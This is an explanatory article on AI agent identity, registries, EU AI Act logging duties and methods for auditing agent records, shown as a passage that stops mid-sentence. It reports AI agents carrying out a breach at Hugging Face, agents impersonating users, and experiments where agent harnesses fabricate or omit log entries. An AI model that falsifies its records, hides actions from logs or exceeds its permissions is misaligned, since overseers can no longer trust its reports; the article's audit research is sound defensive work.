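# External audit of AI system records and linked registries of verified AI systems

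## What are AI registries and external audits of AI records?

An AI registry is a maintained list that assigns identifiers to AI systems and records verified facts about them. In an external audit of AI records, an outside body tests the claims of the company running a system against logs (time-ordered records of events in the system) and other evidence. Both are meant for people who must deal with an AI system they did not build and cannot inspect. Much of the recent interest concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending email or making payments, with limited supervision.

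Suppose a health insurer receives a claim for $4,100 from an AI agent that presents itself as a hospital's billing agent. Before paying, the insurer wants to know who is responsible for the agent, whether it is the version that an auditor examined in the spring, and whether to trust its record of which patient files it read. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to illustrate two risks. An impostor's agent could pose as the hospital's and file fraudulent claims, and an insurer worried about impostors could turn away honest agents.

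As of July 2026, the open web still had no common way to prove who owns an AI agent or establish who is responsible for its actions, according to Constantin's *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026). Engineers built digital identity for people and legally constituted organisations, but CEPS's *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) calls that premise increasingly strained. Many companies cannot tell their own agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity. The rest run them on shared access keys or on credentials made for human staff.

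Requests made by an agent on someone's behalf, as in the insurer's situation, account for a minority of automated traffic. More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). But *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a study of 2025 traffic by the security firm Human Security, in which crawlers and scrapers that collect data made up nearly all AI-driven traffic. Agents carrying out tasks in a browser accounted for about 1.7% of it.

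### The parties

The developer builds the system. The term can cover the company that trained the underlying model, a firm that added software around it, or both. The operator, usually called the "deployer" in research papers, deploys and runs the system. In the insurance case, the operator might be a billing-software firm. The hospital is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The insurer is the relying party, which uses a registry entry or some other proof to decide whether to deal with the agent. An auditor tests claims about the system, and a registry keeper maintains the list.

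One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops and operates ChatGPT, while Microsoft runs OpenAI's models inside its own products. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors* warns that auditing suffers when people treat such roles as interchangeable. If the billing agent overcharges, for example, the fault may lie in the model, the billing firm's configuration or the hospital's instructions. The evidence is also held in different places. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the operator can generally see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas an outside service sees only the part that concerns it. The insurer has the claim but not the steps that led to it, and for those it depends on the operator's logs or on someone who has examined them.

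### Registries, directories and marketplaces

A directory is for finding agents. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a typical query as a search for agents that can summarise regulated clinical material and return the result in a particular data format. A marketplace distributes agents or add-ons under its owner's rules; *AgentHub* (2025) cites the ChatGPT plugin store and Amazon's Alexa skills store. A registry, in the strict sense, lets someone who has already encountered an agent look up whether it is the one listed and what, if anything, has been checked about it. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) makes much the same distinction between "directory-first" services, which begin with searchable descriptions, and its own design, which checks trust before discovery.

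In practice, the word "registry" is used more loosely. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five designs under that name, and one of them, the A2A Agent Card, is a file containing an agent's description of its own capabilities. Some products are borderline cases, such as the AGNTCY directory, which attaches cryptographic signatures to its entries. The keeper of a product called a registry may check nothing before adding an entry, so a relying party has to ask what was checked.

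### Inferred, declared and verified identity

Without outside help, the insurer can still infer something about a visitor from network addresses, timing and behaviour. It can also set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. But *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that CAPTCHAs detect that a visitor is not human without identifying which system it is. Such inference might tell the insurer that the visitor is probably a bot, but it will rarely reveal whose bot it is.

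A declared identity is what the operator states about its own system. For example, many websites block OpenAI's crawler by looking for the name "GPTBot" in incoming requests. This works only as long as the visitor gives its real name, and any attacker can copy such a name. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's training data, intended use and test results, also belong at this level. Otsuka and colleagues describe them as disclosures, since they give no cryptographic assurance that the model now running is the one described.

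A system has a verified identity when another party has checked stated facts about it. According to Chan and colleagues, a relying party can use that check only if the ID has not been altered, the claimed author really wrote it, it belongs to the system presenting it, and the relying party trusts the author. Tampering and forgery violate the first two conditions, and both have fairly standard technical remedies. Copying is harder to prevent because a genuine ID attached to an impostor's agent still meets those two conditions. The paper suggests binding each ID cryptographically to the agent's individual outputs. It does not address trust in the author, which is a social question.

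### Signing and checking a record

The technical remedies use two tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. For example, the widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A digital signature is a code that someone makes with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key, which the owner publishes.

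The hospital's $4,100 claim shows how they work together, with numbers far too small for real use. In this example, the hash is the sum of the digits in the amount, which is 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5. The hospital's secret key is 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33.

- To sign, the hospital's software raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 14. It sends the claim with 14 attached.
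- To check, the insurer raises 14 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 5. That matches the digits of the claim.
- If a thief changes the amount to $4,400 on the way, the digits add up to 8. The signature still yields 5, and the insurer rejects the claim.

This toy example is easy to break because a claim for $1,400 also adds up to 5, and anyone could guess a secret key this small. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find two records with the same hash, and real keys in this scheme, called RSA, are hundreds of digits long.

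A successful check shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed and that the signer had the hospital's secret key. The signer might not be the hospital, because keys can be stolen. Signatures protect a log's integrity, meaning that its entries have not changed since they were written, but not its completeness, meaning that it contains every relevant event. An operator can leave embarrassing events out of a log and still sign it.

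The insurer also needs to know that the public key is the hospital's, which a registry can confirm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares this to a bank lending to a company. The bank looks the company up in the state register and contacts the people named there, rather than trusting whoever asks for the loan. The paper proposes a public registry that stores the public keys of companies run through AI agents. An agent would sign with its secret key, and the other side would check the signature against the registered public key in milliseconds. The registry would then be a trust anchor, a party that others accept without further proof and rely on to check everything else.

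Signatures also make it possible to issue credentials, which are signed statements of facts about a system that others can check. An auditor might sign one stating that version 4.2 of the billing agent passed a named test on a given date, and the operator could present it to any insurer. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2025), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a format for credentials. Credentials usually expire, but an issuer who learns of a problem before then can withdraw one, which is called revocation.

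### Why "verified" does not mean "safe"

A valid signature on a credential does not make its contents true. As W3C wrote in the 2024 candidate text of its standard, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." The auditor may have been careless, or may have linked to documentation for the wrong version.

Even an accurate credential mostly describes what an agent is. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that it cannot guarantee what the agent will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, and an attacker can insert instructions into the text an agent reads without changing the model. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) recount that OpenAI's agents autonomously carried out a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI. A registry might have made the tracing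 faster, but a verified identity alone would probably not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI was already a very well-known developer.

### Where the ideas came from

The proposals for auditing came first. By 2020 more than 80 organisations working on AI had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether anyone followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test with evidence and argument. They compared the situation with aviation, where passengers trust laws, norms and institutions more than the manufacturer's publicity. Their ten recommendations included a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, and standards for audit trails, the logs that let an investigator retrace a system's steps. They admitted that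 AI auditors had no established techniques yet. They also thought verification would not be enough by itself, because some important claims cannot be verified and because governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Work on identifying AI agents followed as agents began to look practical. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, assesses three ways for society to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. An "agent card" linked to the identifier could hold test results, past incidents and the names of those responsible, so a regulator who received reports of a scam could use the identifier to find the operator. Chan and colleagues worried about surveillance, since a detailed record of what someone's agent does is close to a record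 of what that person does, and they did not recommend adopting the measures immediately.

*IDs for AI Systems*, published later in 2024, described how the identifier would work. It would resemble an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of one plane. An ID would point to one instance of a system, roughly a single chat session, and carry or link to information about it. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and wanted services to stay open to systems without an ID. They did not settle how people who run agents on their own machines would get one.

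This kind of ID does not show that the hospital authorised the billing agent to file claims. In January 2025, South and colleagues addressed this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that already let people give one online service access to their account at another. In their scheme, a user logs in with an identity provider, registers an agent there and then signs a delegation token. The token contains hashes of the user's and the agent's ID tokens, limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry date or a way to revoke it. If someone tries to move the permission to a different agent, the hashes will not match.

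Practice has been slow to follow. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) found that agents often still impersonate their users, so the services they use cannot tell a person from a program. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (November 2026) described approaches that still differed in how they establish delegation, limit it and maintain those limits while an agent works.

### Why audits and registries need each other

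An auditor examines a particular version of a system over particular dates, but the operator keeps changing the model, instructions and tools. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the audit was done can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once the key assumptions behind them fail. This requires a way for outsiders to tell that the system has changed, such as a registered identifier that changes with it. Documentation alone has been unreliable for this. Chan and colleagues observed that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card that described it.

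Registration without auditing has the opposite weakness. The European Union's AI Act requires registration of certain high-risk systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that this duty does not tie a system's behavior while running to the contents of its registry entry. The paper adds that the duty does not cover agents outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, which are probably most agents. The insurer would have the same problem with any registry that confirmed only the hospital's legal name. It would know whom to sue but would have no more reason than before to believe the $4,100 figure.

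## What records must AI systems keep?

To check the hospital's $4,100 claim, an auditor would need records made when the agent filed it. Record-keeping rules specific to AI systems are only now emerging. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but not before December 2027, and it specifies which fields to log for only one kind of system. Standards bodies are drafting more detailed requirements, but these are not binding law.

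### One entry in an agent's log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives sample log entries for a fictional firm's agent that summarises documents and emails them. In much the same format, the billing agent's entry for the $4,100 claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | tx-204 | Find the same claim in the insurer's log, or in any other log that uses the identifier |
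| Agent and version | billing-agent/4.2 | Check whether this is the version that passed an audit |
| Subject | user:okafor | Find and interview the employee on whose behalf the agent acted |
| Tool | submit_claim | Compare the action with the list of tools the agent was allowed to use |
| Arguments | amount: 4100; hash of attached invoice: 7be0… | Compare the amount with what the insurer received, and test whether the invoice on file is the one the agent sent |
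| Authorisation | grant g-817, from the hospital's authorisation server | Look up the permission in the server's own log and see what it covered |
| Time | 14 April 2026, 10:02:14 | Work out whether the permission was valid, and which instructions were in force, at that moment |

An action's arguments are the details that determine its effect. Without them, an auditor could see from the entry that the agent filed a claim, but not whether the amount was $4,100 or $41,000.

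The authorisation field is useful because it points an auditor to a second log. A grant is a permission from a separate server, which keeps its own record of what it has allowed. In another of Zhao's sample entries, the agent emails an attachment to a press address. That entry has only a note that a user confirmed the email in the agent's own chat window, so an auditor has no grant to look up on the server.

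The table still does not show which patient files the agent had read, which was one of the insurer's original questions. To answer it, the operator would have to log each file the agent opened as a separate event.

### What an agent could do and what it did

Zhao also distinguishes records by when they exist, following a benchmark called CatchBench. The declared configuration exists before the agent starts. It includes the tools the agent may call and the approvals it is supposed to obtain, so it shows what the agent could do. In Zhao's example, the configuration lets the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. An auditor could fairly criticise that configuration, but could not tell from it which emails the agent sent in March.

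A record made during a run contains the steps so far. Someone watching it can stop an agent that has begun to open the wrong patient files, but cannot know how the run will end. The record of a finished run shows what the agent did, as far as the log captured it. An auditor usually needs both this record and the configuration, because a list of actions does not show which ones the operator had allowed.

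### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding on promotions at work. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, so AI that controls an insulin pump can also count as high-risk. A billing agent that only files claims would probably fall outside both annexes.

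In the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The log has to cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

- spotting situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale;
- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

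In the Act, a "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, usually the developer. A "deployer" is the operator.

The Act names minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, reproduces them in a guide for companies:

- **Period of use:** the date and time at which each use started and ended. An auditor can compare these with the hours when the user had permission to search.
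- **Reference database:** the collection of images or other data against which the system checked its input. This shows whether the user searched the right watchlist.
- **Matching input:** the data that produced a match, which lets an auditor repeat the comparison.
- **People who verified the result:** the staff who checked the match, whom an auditor can then question.

Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant. AESIA's non-binding guide suggests some common attributes of a record, including a unique identifier, the user or system that logged the event, and the context in which it arose.

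Article 12 does not require tamper-evidence, a technical way to detect whether anyone has changed the log afterwards. A file that the operator could secretly edit might satisfy the article's wording, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements could rule out the crudest cases. AESIA's guide goes further and recommends that records be accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes.

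Zhao also points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Suppose an operator advertises that a person approves every payment its AI system makes. The operator could keep a long log of the system's inputs, outputs and errors and still have no record of who approved each payment.

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor the system, and to suspend its use and tell the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a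 risk.

Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. With an AI agent, the developer may hold the record of what the model produced while the operator holds the record of what the tools did. Each would have to keep its own part, but neither article requires common identifiers that would let an auditor match the two records.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation left the wording of the three articles alone, but several of its other provisions affect how much they will achieve:

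- **Older systems are largely exempt.** If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **Some products may get lighter duties.** The Commission can limit certain requirements for Annex I products where other EU product law protects people equally well. These include Article 12 and the provider's duty to keep logs, but not the deployer's.
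- **The AI Office can demand more.** This is the Commission body that supervises, among others, most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to retain any data and documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance.

The exemption for older systems could matter a good deal for AI agents, depending on which of their operators' frequent changes count as significant.

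### Standards still in draft

The missing detail is supposed to come from technical standards. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard can be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A logging standard could therefore determine, in practice, which fields most companies record.

Two standards for AI system logging are in preparation. The European draft prEN 18229-1 also covers transparency and human oversight, while the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers only logging. AESIA listed both as under development in December 2025. Seven months later, the European Union's amending regulation cited delays in the standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Until final texts exist, companies designing logs for 2027 have to guess at some of what an assessor will expect.

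The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, is working on a draft that builds on OAuth and describes how to manage an agent's identity and permissions. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that the draft was still an individual submission with unfinished security sections. By September, an IETF working group had adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

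According to Zhao, the IETF draft goes further than Article 12 by requiring audit records to be tamper-evident and setting seven minimum fields for them. The fields include the action an agent requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect. For example, a billing agent's log could meet the minimum by recording submit_claim without the $4,100 argument. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, asks operators to log such arguments. The IETF draft is also a work in progress, and its requirements bind only those who choose to implement it.

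The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft, NIST AI 300-1, on documentation rather than logs. Zhao notes that it covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. For the billing agent, that would mean documenting the language model but not the software that decides when a person must approve a claim, which the insurer probably cares about more.

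Experts broadly support the general aim of auditability. It is one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents that came out of an international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026.

### Joining actions to decisions

Even a detailed log of actions may not show who approved this use of the agent. That information is often in emails, tickets and meeting notes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording it in the same log as the technical events.

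Their scheme has three types of governance record. An approval authorises something, such as using a dataset or releasing a model version. A waiver permits a departure from the normal controls, for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each record includes the name of the person responsible, their reasons, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

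What connects these records to the technical ones is a set of shared identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. Every entry also has its own identifier, a time, the system and actor involved, the type of event, free-form details, and hashes that tie it to the entry before. Applied to the billing agent, part of the trail might read:

1. **2 March, evaluation:** model billing-4.2 passes a test of billing accuracy.
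2. **5 March, approval:** the compliance manager authorises billing-4.2 for the deployment hospital-east, for claims under $5,000.
3. **6 March, deployment:** billing-4.2 goes live at hospital-east.
4. **10 April, configuration change:** an engineer gives hospital-east new instructions for billing follow-up visits.
5. **14 April, action:** the agent at hospital-east files the $4,100 claim.

An auditor can select all entries marked hospital-east and sort them by time. The claim is under the $5,000 limit, but the agent filed it four days after a change that nobody appears to have approved. A waiver that allowed small changes to go live before review might explain this. Without the shared identifier, the auditor would have to use memos and interviews to work out which approval belonged to which deployment. The sample entry in the table above has a version number but no deployment identifier,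 so the operator would need to add one.

The common format also makes some checks automatic. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a sector could add its own rules to the format, such as requiring an approval before any high-risk deployment. Software could then flag high-risk deployments that had no approval.

Auditors often have to trace records from one company to another. In one of the paper's two scenarios, a hospital group uses a vendor's AI system to draft notes of patient visits. Several months after launch, the group's safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. The vendor knows how it trained the model, while the hospital group knows which clinics used which version. If the vendor will not share its raw logs, it can publish a signed reference to an entry in its records, along with the model version and hashes of the relevant files. An auditor can then confirm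 that both sets of records concern the same model without seeing the vendor's data.

In the other scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint again arrives months after the launch. The AI Act's six-month minimum could be too short in such cases. An investigator who started in the eighth month might find that the operator had lawfully deleted the relevant entries.

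Both scenarios are hypothetical. Ojewale and colleagues did build a small open-source library that records training, deployment and approval events, which suggests that the engineering is manageable. They leave to later studies how auditors would use such a trail and whether having one changes how companies behave. A busy system can generate millions of entries, so auditors would need software to search and summarise them. Ojewale and colleagues also advise logging as little personal content as possible, and caution that a trail gives the order of events but not their causes. In the billing example, an auditor would know that the instructions changed before the agent filed the claim, but would still have to find out whether the change affected the amount.

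## How does an auditor test a claim against records?

An auditor first settles what the claim means and which records would show whether it is true, and then compares records that different parties wrote. Suppose the billing firm advertises that "a person approves every claim our agent files". In the trail described above, a compliance manager approved the agent to file claims under $5,000, almost six weeks before it filed the one for $4,100. The firm could argue that this counts as approval. The insurer probably assumed that somebody had looked at the bill. The disagreement is about the meaning of "approves", so more logging would not settle it.

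### Fixing the claim in advance

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for deciding.

The billing firm's policy might require a named employee to approve the amount of each claim before the agent files it. The scope might be every claim from hospital-east in April, and the records might be the agent's log, the authorisation server's log and the insurer's list of claims received. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to test against records. Zhao wants the auditor and the operator to agree on the decision rule before either looks at the records. Otherwise the operator could read the records first and then choose a meaning of "approves" that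 fits them.

For a claim that every action of some kind followed a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval has to be complete for the period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each action followed the policy.
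- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing one.

"Undecidable" comes from an earlier framework by an overlapping group of researchers. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a record must contain before an auditor can judge a single action. They arrive at five requirements, which the billing agent's log could fail in different ways:

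| Requirement | The auditor's question | How the billing log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It has the call to submit_claim but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It has the claim but not an earlier version that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that filed the claim but not the agent that delegated the task |
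| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An engineer could edit the file without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant log entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however long the log is.

They grade integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only storage (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained entries and signed entries. They also propose an "Auditability Card" on which a developer would answer five questions, one for each requirement, and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing.

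Keeping such records seems to add little delay. A tool by some of the same researchers checks each action before it runs and writes a signed record of it. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. But all the evidence in the paper comes from the researchers' own tools, and they have not carried out a complete audit of any deployed system. They also don't say how complete a log has to be to pass. The framework covers only rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", so it can't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

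### What the method borrows from accountants

Accountants already refuse to test vague claims. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) governs assurance work on matters other than past financial statements. Before accepting a job, the practitioner must determine that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and must expect to be able to obtain the evidence. If these preconditions are not met and cannot be fixed, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. Here, Zhao's policy serves as the criteria, and the named records are the evidence.

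Zhao also uses a distinction from ISA 315, a standard for financial audits, between completeness and occurrence (whether recorded events happened). ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that auditors test the two in opposite directions. To check that recorded sales occurred, they pick entries in the sales ledger and look for the matching customer orders and dispatch notes. To check completeness, they start with the orders and look for the ledger entries.

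To audit the billing agent, the auditor would pick claims from the agent's log and ask the insurer whether they arrived. The auditor would then pick claims from the insurer's list and look for them in the log, because starting only from the log would never turn up a claim that the log left out.

The method doesn't cover sampling, auditor independence or materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter). An accountant who found one unapproved email among 20,000 might well call it immaterial. Under Zhao's rule, that email contradicts the claim, which seems fair if the operator advertised that "every" email was approved.

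### One claim, five sets of evidence

Zhao's worked case is a teaching example with invented records, and no agent was run to produce them. It uses the agent mentioned earlier, which summarises documents and emails them. The firm that runs the agent states that a person approves every external email.

The auditable version of this claim is much narrower and covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026, under version 3 of policy P-7. Each email must fall within a grant that the firm's authorisation server issued, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. Grants that the agent obtained on its own behalf do not count. One grant can list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve a batch.

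The evidence comes from three logs. The agent writes one itself, the authorisation server records grants in another, and a mail gateway records deliveries in the third. Every external email has to pass through the gateway, which computes the hash of each attachment itself.

In the first case, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.

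The three logs are consistent for the email labelled tx-19. The server recorded that a user named Alvarez approved grant g-5531 at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The agent's entry, three seconds later, contains that grant's number, and the gateway delivered the email a second after that. The recipient and the attachment's hash are the same in all three logs. This email met P-7, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March before supporting the claim.

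Email tx-23 went to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The gateway delivered it, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant covering it. The email therefore broke P-7, which contradicts the claim about March. Alvarez may have fully intended to send it, but the records show only that the chat window logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, and P-7 requires a grant.

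The agent's entry for tx-31 also lacks a grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the gap in the records doesn't establish a breach. The auditor gives this email a verdict of undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In the final variation, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. The log contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The claim about March covers only emails the agent sent, so the verdict on the fourth email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it. The IAASB similarly requires accountants to work out what further procedures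 would resolve a conflict between two sources.

The verdicts on tx-23 and tx-31 give firms an incentive to lose records. A firm that keeps a complete grant log can be caught breaking its policy, but if it loses the log, the verdict is "undecidable". Reporting the loss separately reduces this incentive only if customers or regulators punish firms for losing logs. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing.

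### Same records, different worlds

The unexplained fourth email is an example of a general problem, for which Zhao gives a short proof. Suppose there are two versions of March. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants, and the firm's claim is true. In the second, the agent also sends email c without a grant and omits it from its log, so the claim is false. The agent's log is the same in both versions.

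An auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict either way. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not. An auditor who must never give a wrong verdict can therefore answer only "undecidable". The same reasoning applies to any evidence that would look the same whether the claim was true or false. Zhao derives three requirements for supporting a claim:

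- **An independent record of actions.** Support is impossible if the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any record outside the control of the team that runs it.
- **Approval bound to the action's details.** Suppose the authorisation server recorded that Okafor, the hospital employee in the sample log entry, approved "a claim" at 10:02, without the amount. That record would look the same whether Okafor had approved $4,100 or $41,000.
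- **Completeness as well as integrity.** If the operator's software never wrote an entry for email c, the signatures and hash chain on the rest of the log still pass every check, even if an outside party holds a copy of the log's signed state.

Some designers of tamper-evident logs acknowledge that these logs cannot show whether the original entries were honest. *AuditWeave* (2026), for example, assumes that the system recorded events honestly and claims only to reveal later changes.

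Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the agent sent 1,000 emails in March. An auditor can contradict the claim with one email that the agent demonstrably sent and a complete grant log with no grant for it, even if the records of the other 999 are missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to match all 1,000 emails with grants and have evidence that the agent sent no others that month.

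Zhao argues that an auditor can check an approval that covers a limited batch of actions. Some people would go further and have a person approve every action separately, but Zhao replies that this may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes.

### How far the assumptions hold

The proof assumes that the independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the team running the agent cannot alter those records. It also assumes that this team may omit actions but never invents them, and that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. The last assumption fails if a colleague gives the approval from the owner's unlocked computer.

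If the independent writer makes mistakes, the impossibility results still hold, because even more versions of March would fit the same records, making claims harder to support. But mistakes can make the other verdicts wrong. The finding against tx-23 relies on the server's log containing no grant, so if the server had silently lost that grant, the auditor would wrongly accuse the firm.

A server can lose entries in this way without any sign in its log. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a service that decides whether an agent may take an action and adds each decision to a hash chain. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs, and seven decisions that the service had already sent out vanished from the chain. Every chain still verified, because losing the newest entries leaves the links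 between the remaining ones intact.

The normal version gave no answer until it had saved the record. It lost nothing in 70 runs, which covered 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. This suggests that engineers can make an independent record quite dependable, although Shaw ran everything on one laptop and did not test power cuts. Saving the record first slowed the service, which handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for a single customer with acceptable delays.

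Shaw also found the opposite discrepancy. The service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the software waiting for them, and another 4,548 that arrived after its two-second deadline. An entry that permits an action therefore does not prove that the agent took it.

Records also vary in how independent they are. In the email case, all three logs belong to the same firm. Its identity team exports the grants and its IT department exports the deliveries, so an executive in charge of both could have the logs changed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises a similar objection to CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service, whose integrity checks require trust in Amazon. Those checks are little help in a dispute with Amazon. The insurer's list of claims received is more independent, since neither the hospital nor the billing firm controls it, but the hospital might reasonably object that the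 insurer has its own interest in the outcome.

Even an accurate and independent mail gateway would have no record of a document if the agent uploaded it through a web form instead of emailing it. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence. The paper acknowledges that this does not help with channels that nobody monitors.

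"Impossible" is also a stricter standard than accountants use. ISAE 3000 requires at most reasonable assurance, which means reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. An auditor could have the agent send a hundred test emails and check whether its log recorded them all. If it did, that would be evidence that the log is usually complete, though it would not meet Zhao's standard. It would be only weak evidence that the operator had not deliberately hidden particular emails.

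### An experiment with false logs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the difference between integrity and completeness by making an agent's software write false logs. They used aider, a coding assistant. Like other agents, aider has a "harness", the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. In 14 runs, they made the harness leave the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, they made it add a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed.

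The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a separate ledger outside the harness, which recorded the harness's traffic with the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log, classing anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the log as a fabrication. This comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods.

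The hash chain was almost certain to fail, since it covers whatever the harness writes, true or false. The ledger's perfect score came from an easy test on a single tool, and the researchers knew in advance what they had falsified. Their later tests are more informative. The researchers fixed the comparison rules for 84 new runs with another company's model before any of the logs existed. They then altered copies of 66 logs, and the comparison caught 64 of them and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals.

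It also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts only one action at a time. When the model sent several at once, the tool rejected them without recording the request or the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved logs were missing actions that the model had requested, mostly for this reason.

Reading a log carefully is much less reliable than checking it against a second record. In an earlier set of 115 altered logs, panels of three human readers spotted 37% of the alterations by majority vote and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered logs. One AI model spotted 49% and wrongly flagged 5%.

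The ledger has limits of its own:

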